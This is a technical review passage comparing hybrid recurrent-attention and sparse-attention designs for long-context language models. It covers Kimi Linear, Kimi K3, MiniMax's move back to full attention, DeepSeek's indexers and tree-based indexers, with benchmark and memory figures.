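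In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) removed RoPE late in training, just before they extended their model's context window. The model scored 85.0 on RULER with 64,000 tokens, compared with 76.9 when they kept RoPE and rescaled it for longer texts. Kimi K3 has no position encoding in any layer, and Raschka knows of no earlier model near the frontier built that way (*Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*).

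### Why hybrids are still quadratic

The recurrent layers of a hybrid take linear time, but every full-attention layer still compares each token with all earlier ones. Total compute therefore still grows with the square of the text's length, though with a smaller constant than in a model that uses full attention in every layer.

If three quarters of the layers in the 8-billion-parameter Llama were recurrent, the cache at a million tokens would shrink from 128 to 32 GiB, and the attention work in prefill would fall from 288 × 10¹⁵ to 72 × 10¹⁵ operations. That is still about four times the 17 × 10¹⁵ operations outside attention. A 3:1 hybrid can process a text twice as long as full attention can with the same number of comparisons, and four times as long with the same cache size.

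A few designs avoid quadratic growth. Samba combines Mamba with sliding-window attention, in which each query attends only to a fixed number of the most recent tokens. Its computation grows linearly with context length, but no layer can look up a distant token exactly, so fixed-size memory again limits recall.

### Recall depends on the ratio

Waleffe and colleagues at NVIDIA published the first large controlled comparison in 2024, training models with 8 billion parameters on up to 3.5 trillion tokens of the same data. Models built only from Mamba or Mamba-2 layers matched the Transformer on many tasks but did worse at copying and at learning from examples in the prompt. A hybrid with 24 Mamba-2 layers and four attention layers beat the Transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average, and roughly matched it on 23 tasks with longer inputs.

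That study compared a few designs at one size. In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained 72 smaller models, half with 340 million parameters and half with 1.3 billion, to separate the effect of the ratio from that of the recurrent layer. The models covered six types of recurrent layer, each on its own and in hybrids with ratios of 24:1, 12:1, 6:1 and 3:1.

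The ratio hardly affected ordinary language tasks. At 1.3 billion parameters, most designs averaged between 0.55 and 0.57 at every ratio, and the Transformer averaged 0.548. But recall, measured with RULER, rose as the researchers added attention, nearly doubling from 24:1 to 3:1. Purely recurrent models scored between about 0.1 and 0.35, while at 3:1 most designs reached the Transformer's score of about 0.42.

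The type of recurrent layer mattered too, but a layer's performance on its own did not predict its performance in a hybrid. Gated DeltaNet had the best language scores on its own. In hybrids, HGRN-2, a linear-attention layer whose decay depends on the token, matched it at 1.3 billion parameters and beat it at 340 million. At the best ratio, hybrids with either layer beat the Transformer on recall by two to five percentage points. Hybrids with RetNet, which uses a fixed decay, had almost no recall even when a quarter of their layers used full attention.

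The RetNet result is odd because the hybrid's attention layers had access to every token and the full Transformer managed the same task. It suggests that a poor recurrent layer can degrade the input to attention or how attention uses it, but the training settings could also be the cause. All the models were small and had a context window of 4,096 tokens, so the study is better evidence for 3:1 as a sensible default than for recall at a million tokens.

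### Kimi Linear against an identical model with full attention

In a much larger test, Zhang and colleagues trained Kimi Linear and a full-attention model with the same recipe on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. Both were mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many feed-forward networks, so each used about 3 billion of its 48 billion parameters per token. The full-attention model used multi-head latent attention (MLA) in every layer, and Kimi Linear used it in every fourth layer. A third model used Gated DeltaNet in place of KDA.

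On short texts, Kimi Linear scored slightly higher than the full-attention model on most tests. It scored 51.0 against 47.2 on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge, and the two were almost level on school mathematics, at 83.9 and 83.7. Its accuracy also rose faster when the researchers trained both models further on mathematics with reinforcement learning.

The long-context tests used inputs of up to 128,000 tokens:

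| Test | Full attention (MLA) | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear with RoPE | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | 81.3 | 80.5 | 78.8 | 84.3 |
| MRCR | 22.6 | 23.9 | 22.0 | 29.6 |
| HELMET, learning from examples | 88.0 | 85.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| LongBench v2 | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.4 | 35.0 |
| Frames (questions that need several documents) | 60.5 | 58.7 | 59.9 | 58.8 |
| RepoQA (finding code in a repository) | 63.0 | 63.0 | 66.5 | 68.5 |
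| Average of all eight tests | 52.2 | 51.2 | 51.8 | 54.5 |

This is good evidence that a hybrid can match full attention at this size, because so much else was equal. But Kimi Linear's lead also depends on removing the position encoding, which the recurrent layers made possible, and on using KDA. With RoPE, its average was just below that of full attention, so replacing three quarters of the attention layers did not by itself improve long-context scores. With Gated DeltaNet instead of KDA, the average was a point below full attention.

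The individual results are also less favorable to the hybrid than the average. Full attention scored higher on LongBench v2 and Frames, which both use questions about real documents. Frames is the closest of these tests to multi-hop reasoning, in which the answer to one lookup determines the next. The differences are one or two points and could be noise, but they are consistent with the weakness MiniMax reported in its own hybrid.

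### Olmo Hybrid

Merrill and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI compared their 7-billion-parameter hybrid, Olmo Hybrid, with the institute's existing model, Olmo 3. Three quarters of Olmo 3's layers use sliding-window attention over the latest 4,096 tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces these with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer, and keeps full attention in the remaining quarter. Because the baseline already mixed two kinds of layer, the experiment mainly shows that a recurrent state works better alongside full attention than a short window does.

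The recurrent state also needs less memory than the window. It takes about 1 MiB per layer, while a window's cache takes 16 MiB even with grouped queries.

Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 each processed about 6 trillion tokens in the main phase of training. Olmo Hybrid reached Olmo 3's final accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, with 49% fewer tokens, and its final loss on web text with 35% fewer. At the end of this phase, Olmo Hybrid was better at mathematics and multiple-choice questions but worse at code. It led in all the main categories only after a further phase of training on selected data.

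In the long-context comparison, both models first used the same rescaled version of RoPE. On RULER, Olmo 3 scored higher at 4,000 tokens (95.8 to 92.8), but Olmo Hybrid scored higher at every longer length, including 64,000 tokens (76.9 to 70.9). Before this test, the researchers had also changed the data and batch size in the second phase of training, so the savings in the first phase are cleaner evidence for the design than the RULER scores.

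Merrill and colleagues also prove that hybrids can do more than either kind of layer alone. Some problems related to running code need both state tracking and recall. For example, a program might swap its variables many times and then use one of them to look up an entry in a long table. The proof that attention alone can't solve such problems relies on an unproven conjecture in complexity theory. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves a related advantage for hybrids that write a chain of thought, without relying on such a conjecture.

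It is less clear that this ability explains why Olmo Hybrid learned general knowledge from fewer tokens, because MMLU doesn't require following a long series of swaps. Merrill and colleagues argue that a more expressive model can use training data more efficiently even on unrelated tasks, but the measured savings would be just as useful if they had another cause, such as better handling of nearby text.

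### Hybrids in released models

Many developers, including those of Nemotron 3 and the newer Qwen models, have adopted hybrids without publishing this kind of comparison. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* combines KDA and full attention at a ratio of 3:1.

These choices show that experienced teams consider the tradeoff worthwhile, but they may be accepting a small loss of quality for a large saving in memory. The models also differ from their predecessors in data, size and training, so we can't isolate the effect of changing the layers from their benchmark scores.

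### Why MiniMax returned to full attention

MiniMax-Text-01, released in January 2025, had 80 layers. Of these, 70 used Lightning Attention, which has the same update rule as RetNet, and 10 used softmax attention. MiniMax built its reasoning model M1 on this hybrid design later that year. In October 2025 it released M2, which had full attention in all 62 layers.

MiniMax's *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* explains that the hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the benchmarks everyone used at the time: MMLU, two tests of reasoning and mathematics, and LongBench, an earlier version of LongBench v2. Clear deficits in complex multi-hop reasoning appeared only at a larger scale. MiniMax then developed tests for this weakness and used them to improve the hybrid.

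*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the technical report on M2, explains why that was not enough. A hybrid that does well on a special test may still fail on harder tasks or in a larger model, and a reliable comparison on hard tasks takes a lot of computation. The report concludes that no efficient variant reliably matched full attention in reasoning, coding and agent work. It also cites practical problems with the software for linear and sparse attention as a reason for the change.

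The report gives no scores for the deficits in Text-01. Its published experiment covers a different design, a version of M2 with sliding-window attention in some layers. MiniMax trained many variants on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens, varying the ratio, the position encoding and the arrangement within and between layers.

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
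| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER, several needles, 32K tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, several needles, 128K tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| RULER, most common words, 128K tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating a rare language into English, using a grammar book in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service), telecom | 32.5 | 21.0 |
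| τ²-Bench (customer service), retail | 62.3 | 67.5 |

The last three rows are from models that MiniMax had also trained to follow instructions. Up to about 32,000 tokens, the differences were small and neither version was consistently better. On longer inputs, the version with windows was significantly worse. Tests on short texts would have missed nearly all of this gap, as they had for Text-01.

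However, this experiment is weak evidence about recurrent hybrids. A sliding-window layer can't directly access anything outside its window, while a recurrent layer can carry information from any distance, though imperfectly. MiniMax also started with a full-attention model and added the windows during continued training, so the model had to unlearn behavior that depended on distant tokens. A hybrid trained from scratch would not have this problem. Olmo Hybrid is the more relevant comparison, and there recurrent layers did better than sliding windows on long texts.

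MiniMax's experience with Text-01 is harder to dismiss, because the company had invested in the design and had reason to want it to work. In its M2 report, MiniMax still expects sub-quadratic attention to become more important as contexts grow. Its next series, M3, uses a form of sparse attention, according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*.

### Kimi K3

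Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is essentially Kimi Linear at a much larger scale. It has 93 layers, 69 with KDA and 24 with gated MLA, and a context window of a million tokens. Each token goes through 16 of 896 experts and uses 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters.

Moonshot AI said in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but outperformed the others it tested. Independent scores were consistent with this. K3 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The next open model scored 51.

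K3 also does well on long inputs. It has the top score on AA-LCR, where answers depend on several documents, which suggests that a hybrid can be good at multi-hop reasoning. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, it scored 90.4 when it kept its whole history in the million-token window instead of summarizing it along the way.

We can't tell from K3's ranking whether its hybrid design made it less capable than full attention would have. No full-attention version of K3 exists for comparison, and training one would mean repeating one of the largest training runs ever made for an open model. Comparing K3 with the closed models ranked above it doesn't answer the question either, because their developers haven't published the designs, and some of those models may also be hybrids.

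Moonshot AI estimates that K3 used training compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, Kimi K2. KDA's share of this gain is unknown, because the company credits KDA together with other changes, including a sparser mixture of experts, better data and "attention residuals", which let each layer draw selectively on earlier layers.

### What could explain the difference?

One possible explanation for MiniMax's trouble is that Text-01 had too small a share of attention layers, one in eight compared with about one in four in K3. Answering a question such as "Where was the director of this film born?" takes two lookups in sequence, first for the director's name and then for the birthplace. If only the attention layers can do such lookups, a model with 10 of them can chain fewer in a single pass than a model with 24. A single-needle test would not reveal this limit because it requires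 only one lookup.

Wang and colleagues' results support this explanation, since recall rose steadily with the share of attention. But several of their designs did nearly as well at 6:1 as at 3:1, and in Moonshot's small models perplexity was only slightly higher at 7:1 than at 3:1. A model that writes out its reasoning can also spread its lookups over many tokens, as M1 did. The ratio probably contributed to the deficits, but the difference in ratio seems too small to explain them alone.

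The update rule is a more likely explanation. Lightning Attention has only a fixed decay, while KDA has a token-dependent decay and the delta rule. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, changing the ratio did not fix the poor recall of the layer with fixed decay, while layers with token-dependent decay matched full attention. But that study overstates the problem for a large model, because Text-01 matched full attention on LongBench and could not have done so with almost no recall.

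Training also differed in ways that are hard to separate. Text-01 used RoPE in its attention layers, and RoPE lowered long-context scores in the Kimi Linear experiment. Moonshot AI had more than a year longer to improve its data and its reinforcement learning methods, and K3 uses more than twice as many parameters per token. The M2 report warns that architectures interact unpredictably with data and training recipes, so a hybrid that fails with one recipe may succeed with another.

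The update rule is therefore the most likely cause, followed by the ratio, but the evidence for both comes from models with at most a few billion active parameters. MiniMax's deficits appeared only at a larger scale, where matched comparisons are missing. The largest matched comparison, Kimi Linear's, used models with 3 billion active parameters, compared with about 46 billion for MiniMax's Text-01. A matched comparison at Text-01's size, with questions that require several lookups across a long text, would be much more informative than another strong score from a hybrid with no matched full-attention model.

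As Raschka describes, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November 2026, keeps all 69 KDA layers but replaces the 24 full-attention layers with sparse attention, in which each query attends to at most 2,048 earlier tokens.

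## Can sparse attention give the same savings?

Sparse attention can remove most of the computation that full attention spends on a long text. It saves less memory than a recurrent state because it keeps an entry for every earlier token or small group of tokens. In most released models, computation still grows with the square of the text's length, but with a much smaller constant. In late 2026 several groups published designs whose computation grows more slowly, but the largest speedups they report are projections.

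### One layer, step by step

DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from late 2025, is a convenient example because sparse attention is the only change to the design of its predecessor, V3.1-Terminus. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report, describes how each layer handles a new token $t$. A small component called the indexer first gives every earlier token $s$ a score:

$$I_{t,s}=\sum_j w_{t,j}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(q_{t,j}\cdot k_s\right)$$

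The short queries $q_{t,j}$ and the weights $w_{t,j}$ come from the current token, the short key $k_s$ comes from the earlier token, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The layer then picks the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and runs ordinary softmax attention on their stored keys and values.

Picking the top 2,048 tokens has no gradient, so the model's prediction errors can't train the indexer. DeepSeek instead trained the indexer to imitate the weights that full attention assigns. It trained only the indexer for the first 2.1 billion tokens, while the model still used full attention. It then trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens with the selection switched on.

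If the indexer picks the right tokens, recall is as exact as in full attention, because the softmax works on the original keys and values. Suppose full attention would give four tokens weights of 90%, 7%, 2% and 1%. With only the first two selected, their weights become 92.8% and 7.2%, and the output barely changes. In general, if the selected tokens hold a share $p$ of the full attention weight, then

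$$o_{\text{sparse}}-o_{\text{full}}=(1-p)\left(o_{\text{sparse}}-o_{\text{rest}}\right)$$

where $o_{\text{rest}}$ is what attention to the skipped tokens alone would return. But if the indexer misses the token with 90%, $p$ drops to at most 0.1 and the fact is missing from the output.

A sparse attention layer can't delete a token that the current query skips, because the next query may need it. *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer* (Lufkin, Dawes and colleagues, 2026) tested this on novels of about 260,000 tokens. It identified the tokens that received most of the attention weight for each query, then combined these sets over more and more queries. The combined set grew toward the entire cache. Sparse attention therefore doesn't slow the growth of the KV cache, since the layer has to keep tokens for later queries.

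The main attention now takes work proportional to $nk$, where each of $n$ tokens attends to $k$ selected ones. The indexer still compares each token with all earlier ones, so its work is quadratic in $n$. Each comparison takes less compute because the indexer has few heads and uses 8-bit arithmetic.

DeepSeek-V3.2 performed about as well as V3.1-Terminus on both short and long texts, and scored four points higher on AA-LCR. Since DeepSeek kept the later stages of training the same, this is good evidence that selection does little harm at up to 128,000 tokens. However, the sparse model was trained on almost a trillion extra tokens, which may have hidden a small drop in performance.

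### Sliding windows and Native Sparse Attention

A sliding window needs no indexer, and its cache stops growing once the window is full. Information from further back can reach the current token only by moving forward one window per layer, and it gets mixed with other content on the way. MiniMax saw long-context scores drop when it used sliding-window attention in a version of M2.

Native Sparse Attention (NSA), a 2025 design, selects tokens by content and is trained with this selection from the start. It summarizes each block of consecutive tokens in one learned key, scores the blocks, and attends to all the tokens in the highest-scoring blocks. According to a blog post, *native sparse attention hardware aligned long context*, NSA's reported speedups over FlashAttention-2 at 64,000 tokens are about 9 times for the forward pass of training, 6 times for the backward pass and 11.6 times for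 decoding. The post also reports better long-context scores for NSA than for full attention.

A later comparison was less favorable. Kubicek, Caciolai and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Sparse Attention*, trained hybrids of about 500 million parameters that differed only in their attention layers. Each sparse version could attend to about 2,560 tokens per query. On RULER with 128,000 tokens, full attention scored 34.7, NSA 19.2 and a sliding window 3.0. The models were small, and the researchers were promoting a rival design, but NSA's lead over the sliding window shows how much even imperfect selection helps.

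### DeepSeek-V4 and V4.1

DeepSeek's next models also shrink what they store. In some layers, DeepSeek-V4 merges the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry and runs the indexer on the merged entries. According to *StreamIndex* (2026), the indexer has 64 heads and picks 512 or 1,024 entries. Other layers compress far more and attend to all the resulting entries. Their compression is up to 128 times, according to vLLM, an open-source project for serving models. A small sliding window keeps recent tokens uncompressed.

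*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) estimates that at a million tokens the larger version, V4-Pro, needs 27% of V3.2's computation per generated token and 10% of its cache, even though V4-Pro uses more parameters per token. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* puts the cache at about 2% of what a common grouped-query design would need. The merging weakens the guarantee of exact recall, because an entry that blends four tokens returns only what the blend preserved, even when the indexer picks the right entry.

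DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, shares work between layers, as described in LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* (2026). Only four of its 40 layers produce compressed keys and values for long-range attention, and only eight run an indexer. The other layers reuse the entries and selections from the most recent layer that computed them. One middle layer also picks up to 2,048 blocks of eight positions for each query, and the indexers after it search only those positions, at most 16,384.

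*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a long-range cache of 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of V4-Flash's. At 1,048,576 tokens, the cache takes 890 MiB, compared with 128 GiB for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Going from 4,000 to a million tokens raises the computation per generated token by only a quarter, if low-precision operations count for less. DeepSeek calls this nearly constant, which is fair within the model's window of a million tokens. But several indexers still search the whole text, so computation per token keeps growing with length. At the same rate, a text of ten million tokens would need about three and a half times as much computation per generated token as one of 4,000.

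### MiniMax M3

MiniMax M3, released in June 2026, uses MiniMax Sparse Attention (MSA) in 57 of its 60 layers, according to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026). This was MiniMax's second departure from full attention, after the linear-attention hybrids it abandoned in 2025.

MSA selects 16 blocks of 128 tokens. Each group of query heads that shares a key-value head makes its own selection, which always includes the block containing the current token. Selecting whole blocks is efficient on a GPU, which can read each block from memory in one piece. A block's score is the highest score of any token in it, so one relevant token is enough to get the block selected. However, this requires the indexer to score every token.

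Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, give the number of operations for a text of $n$ tokens as

$$F_{\text{full}}=2H_q d_h\,n^2,\qquad F_{\text{MSA}}=H_{kv}\,d_{\text{idx}}\,n^2+4H_q d_h\,kB\,n$$

where $H_q$ is the number of query heads, $H_{kv}$ the number of key-value heads, $d_h$ and $d_{\text{idx}}$ the sizes of the heads in the main attention and the indexer, and $kB$ the 2,048 selected tokens. For 64 query heads, 4 key-value heads and a size of 128 throughout, full attention takes 16 times as many operations as MSA at 131,072 tokens and 28.4 times as many at 1,048,576. The ratio can never exceed 32, however long the text gets, because both formulas contain $n^2$. At a million tokens, the indexer already does 89% of MSA's arithmetic.

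Lai and colleagues report the same 28.4-fold saving for a 109-billion-parameter model that they trained from scratch, once with MSA and once with grouped-query attention. The two versions did about equally well on benchmarks. On an NVIDIA H800, prefill was 14.2 times as fast with MSA and decode was 7.6 times as fast, so hardware overheads and memory traffic removed half or more of the theoretical gain.

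| Model | What a query reads in a sparse layer | Reported gain at 1 million tokens | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 512 or 1,024 merged entries and a window | 73% less computation per token, 90% smaller cache | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 512 or 1,024 merged entries and a window | 90% less computation per token, 93% smaller cache | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 512 compressed positions and 128 recent tokens | About 75% smaller cache | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
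| MSA test model | 16 blocks of 128 tokens | Prefill 14.2 times and decode 7.6 times as fast | The same model with grouped-query attention |
| MiniMax M3 | 16 blocks of 128 tokens | Prefill over 9 times and decode over 15 times as fast | MiniMax's previous model |

The figures for M3 come from MiniMax's release announcement. M3 and its predecessor differ in more than their attention, so the MSA test model is better evidence about the attention design. The models in the DeepSeek comparisons also differ in size and training, so their benchmark scores can't show how much compression reduces quality.

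### When the indexer becomes the bottleneck

A quadratic indexer is practical below about a million tokens. Lufkin and colleagues cite measurements in which indexing takes 60 to 90% of the time in sparse layers near that length. At 10 million tokens, Kubicek and colleagues found that indexing took 98% of prefill time in one layer of GLM-5.3-Flash, a sparse model from the Chinese company Z.ai. If indexing took no time, prefill in that layer would be 58 times as fast.

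Most remedies reduce this cost by a constant factor. DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.3-Flash merge keys in groups of four before scoring them. *IndexCache* (2026) lets layers reuse one another's selections, as V4.1 does. Changing how the cost grows with context length requires an indexer that skips most of the text without scoring it.

One way to do this is to group the keys, score one representative per group, and then score only the keys in the highest-scoring groups. *AttentionIndex* (2026) groups similar keys into $C$ clusters and then scores $B$ candidates from the best ones, so each query needs about $C+B$ scores instead of $n$. With 1,000 clusters and 8,000 candidates, a query over a million tokens would need about 9,000 scores. If the clusters keep a fixed size, however, $C$ grows in proportion to the text, and the total over all queries is quadratic again. Avoiding this requires grouping the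 clusters themselves into a tree.

### Zyphra Hierarchical Attention

Lufkin and colleagues at the AI company Zyphra build such a tree over the KV cache. Every $C$ consecutive keys get a summary, every $C$ summaries get their own summary, and so on for $L$ levels. With $C=4$ and $L=6$, each top-level node covers 4,096 tokens, so a text of 262,144 tokens has only 64 top-level nodes.

A useful summary has to predict how much attention weight a future query would put on the whole group. For a query $q$, this is the sum of $\exp(q\cdot k/\sqrt{d})$ over the group's keys. The logarithm of that sum is a convex function of $q$, so its tangents never lie above it. The layer stores tangents at up to 16 learned "reference queries" and uses the highest tangent value at $q$ as its estimate. The reference queries are the only new parameters, adding 81,920 to a model with 35 billion.

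At each level, the query selects the smallest set of nodes that holds at least a share $p$ of the estimated weight, then moves down to their children. With $R$ reference queries and $S_\ell$ nodes selected at level $\ell$, it computes about

$$R\Big(\frac{n}{C^L}+C\sum_{\ell=2}^{L}S_\ell\Big)$$

scores and finally attends to $C\,S_1$ tokens. The first term stays small if the tree gets deeper as the text grows. In the researchers' measurements, the number of selected nodes grew as $n^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ below 1. The total for a text then grows roughly as $n^{1+\alpha}$, which is slower than $n^2$ but faster than $n$.

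Lufkin and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an existing open model. They froze its weights and trained only the reference queries, on a billion tokens. With the six-level tree and $p=0.95$, the model read 1 to 6% of the cache and scored 93.3% on RULER, compared with 96.0% with full attention. Its scores on mathematics, coding and other long-context tests were within noise of the original's. A second model, which has no position encoding, lost more accuracy on retrieval.

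These results stop at 256,000 tokens, and the researchers have not released optimized GPU code. All the speedups are estimates from a model of how fast the hardware could run the method. The model predicts that decoding with the method becomes faster than full attention at about 48,000 tokens and faster than MSA at about 480,000. It assumes a lighter configuration (one reference query, $C=8$ and $p=0.75$) than the one that scored 93.3%.

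A fixed $p$ is a problem in deep trees because each level discards some of the weight. At $p=0.95$, six levels keep about $0.95^6=74\%$ of it. At $p=0.75$, the five levels projected for a billion tokens keep only 24%. In an experiment with six levels and $p=0.7$, which keeps about 12%, accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 93.1% to 44.0%. Raising $p$ with depth would protect accuracy, but the query would then select nearly every node near the top, making the cost quadratic again. Lufkin and colleagues say that $p$ has to change with depth at a rate that suits the text, and they don't yet know whether texts of many millions of tokens allow this.

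### Latent Sparse Attention

A summary of consecutive tokens can hide a relevant key. If one key in a block of 128 matches the query and the rest are unrelated, the block's average hardly matches at all. Latent Sparse Attention, from the London company Prefrontal AI and ETH Zurich, groups keys by similarity instead, so that each group's average (its centroid) resembles every key in the group.

The layer first projects each key into a learned space of 64 dimensions and merges every four consecutive keys. Within each stretch of 512 tokens, it then joins the most similar keys until 64 clusters remain, averaging eight tokens each. For each query, it selects the clusters whose centroids match best and attends to up to 4,096 of their original tokens, along with the latest 512 tokens and the first four.

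Kubicek and colleagues offer two ways to search the clusters. Flat search scores every centroid, about $n/8$ per query, so prefill is still quadratic. Tree search groups the clusters again, about four at a time, and keeps the best 2,048 nodes at each level. Each level takes roughly 8,000 to 12,000 scores, and a text four times as long adds only one level. The work per query therefore grows as $\log n$, and the indexer's work for the whole text grows as $n\log n$.

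The headline speedups all come from flat search. At 10 million tokens, it made prefill in one layer 22.7 times as fast as GLM-5.3-Flash's own sparse attention and 72.4 times as fast as full attention in Qwen3.8-27B. For the complete Qwen model on one set of H200 chips, it cut the time to the first token from 76 minutes to about 8, a 9.2-fold speedup over full attention. Scoring blocks of four consecutive tokens instead of clusters did nearly as well, with an 8.0-fold speedup. Clusters had a clearer advantage in decode, where they were 2.9 times as fast as full attention and blocks were slightly slower than full attention. At a million tokens, clusters did not speed up decode.

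Accuracy mostly held up. On RULER at 10 million tokens, the Qwen model scored 63.9 with flat search and 59.9 with full attention, though both scores come from only 20 prompts per task and the length is far beyond what the model was built for. With GLM-5.3-Flash, flat search scored 66.8 and tree search 55.8. Tree search, the sub-quadratic version, was therefore less accurate on this model, and it was also slightly slower at 10 million tokens. Kubicek and colleagues expect it to become faster than flat search in prefill only beyond that length.

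When the small hybrid from the NSA comparison was trained with clusters from the start, using flat search, it scored 32.2 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, close to full attention's 34.7, and the long-context phase of training ran 1.24 times as fast. This suggests that a large part of NSA's loss came from how it chose tokens rather than from reading so few.

### SubQ

Subquadratic, a start-up that launched in May 2026 with $29 million, says the compute its attention needs grows only in proportion to the length of the text. According to *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026), the company replaced the full attention in an existing open-weight model, then trained the model further on about a trillion tokens of books, documents and code. The model found a single needle in 98% of cases at 12 million tokens and scored 99.12% on RULER at 128,000 tokens. Appen, a data company, verified the benchmark results.

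Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) followed on December 2. Savant accepts 4 million tokens, though the company had advertised a window of 12 million in May. Its chief executive told Kyt Dotson (2026) of SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, that customers needed time to adjust to such large windows.

Both announcements say that the layer chooses tokens by their content and does so in linear time. Neither explains how the layer finds the right tokens without scoring all of them. For the mechanism, they refer readers to a technical report on the June model.

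Savant's scores come from Subquadratic itself. It reports 92.6% on RULER at 4 million tokens, which would be far better than anything Kubicek and colleagues measured at 10 million. On AA-LCR, Savant scored 84.5% and GPT-6 Luna 84.2%, but those texts have only about 100,000 tokens, so the scores are weak evidence of performance with a window 40 times as large. Savant's 68% on LongBench v2 is more relevant, since some of that benchmark's texts are very long.

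The company's timings fit its claim of linear growth but don't establish it. Savant takes 10.28 seconds to return its first token at 1 million tokens and 45.00 seconds at 4 million, or 4.4 times as long. The timings would be the same if most of the time grew linearly and a small part grew quadratically, with the quadratic part rising from 3% of the total at 1 million tokens to 11% at 4 million. Outside tests at several lengths up to 4 million tokens would help settle whether the growth is linear.

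| Design | Claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Sparse Attention, flat search | Prefill in one layer 22.7 times as fast as GLM-5.3-Flash's sparse attention at 10 million tokens | Measured |
| Latent Sparse Attention, flat search | First token from the whole GLM model 2.2 to 5.8 times as fast at 10 million tokens | Measured |
| Latent Sparse Attention, tree search | Prefill in one layer over 90 times as fast as GLM-5.3-Flash's at 100 million tokens | Projected |
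| Zyphra Hierarchical Attention | Decode in one layer 373 to 417 times as fast as full attention at 1 billion tokens | Projected |
| SubQ 1.1 Small | One layer 56 times as fast as FlashAttention-2 at 1 million tokens | Reported by the company |
| SubQ Savant | 575 times fewer operations per layer than full attention at 4 million tokens | Operation count by the company |

### Sparse attention or a fixed-size state?

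| | Recurrent state | Sparse attention that scores every key | Sparse attention with a tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Fixed | Grows with the text | Grows with the text |
| Work per new token | Fixed | Grows with the text, slowly | Grows more slowly than the text |
| Work to read the text | Linear | Quadratic, with a small constant | Between linear and quadratic |
| Recall of a distant detail | Only if the state has kept it | Exact if the indexer selects it | Exact if the search selects it at every level |

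Sparse attention has an advantage over recurrent layers in recall because its indexer selects tokens for each query, while what a recurrent layer keeps is determined before the question arrives. Sparse attention does worse when an answer depends on a little information from everywhere in the text, as in counting the most common words. A fixed number of selected tokens may also become too small as the text gets longer. For example, 2,048 tokens is 1.6% of a text of 131,072 tokens but only 0.2% of a million.

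Synthetic tests probably make selection look easier than it is. Lufkin and colleagues measured what share of 16-token chunks held 90% of full attention's weight at about 64,000 tokens. The median was 2.3% on the synthetic benchmark RULER, 11.7% on software repairs and 15.0% on novels. If the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis holds, any indexer that runs in truly sub-quadratic time must also miss relevant tokens on some inputs.

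The memory difference is smaller than it appears in the table. Kimi K3's recurrent matrices take about 207 MiB at any length, and the compressed cache of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reaches that size only at about 244,000 tokens. K3 is a much larger model, but the comparison shows that compression can keep a growing cache small enough to be practical at lengths people use now. At tens of millions of tokens, a fixed state would again have a clear advantage.

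Sparse attention has the same limits as full attention in state tracking. That is one reason to combine it with recurrent layers, as Kimi K3.1 Pro and the small hybrids of Kubicek and colleagues do.

A design from the Chinese company Kuaishou combines sparse attention with compressed memory. *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that inserts a summary token after every few tokens of text (eight in the report's main example). Three of every four layers attend to recent text in full and keep one merged entry for each 1,024 tokens further back. The fourth layer uses the summaries to select blocks of the original text, then attends to the exact tokens in those blocks. At 128,000 tokens, a version with 1.9 billion parameters had a cache 73.7% smaller than a full-attention model's and processed prompts 2.16 times as fast. The compressed memory still grows with the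 text, though about a thousand times more slowly than an ordinary cache, and the search for blocks is still quadratic. The model retrieved facts better than the full-attention model, but selecting blocks lowered its scores on finding frequent words.

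## How much do these designs save in practice?

At a million tokens, a hybrid with three recurrent layers for each full-attention layer needs about a quarter of the memory of a full-attention model and can generate text about six times as fast. At a few thousand tokens it saves almost nothing and may need more memory. Some of the saving is also lost in serving, because developers wrote most serving software for KV caches and had to rebuild parts of it for recurrent states.

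### Kimi K3's memory

Kimi K3 makes a good worked example because Moonshot AI published its configuration. For each token, each of its 24 MLA layers caches a latent vector of 512 numbers and 64 more that in other MLA models carry the token's position. At 2 bytes per number, one token adds

$$24\times(512+64)\times 2=27{,}648\text{ bytes}=27\text{ KiB}$$

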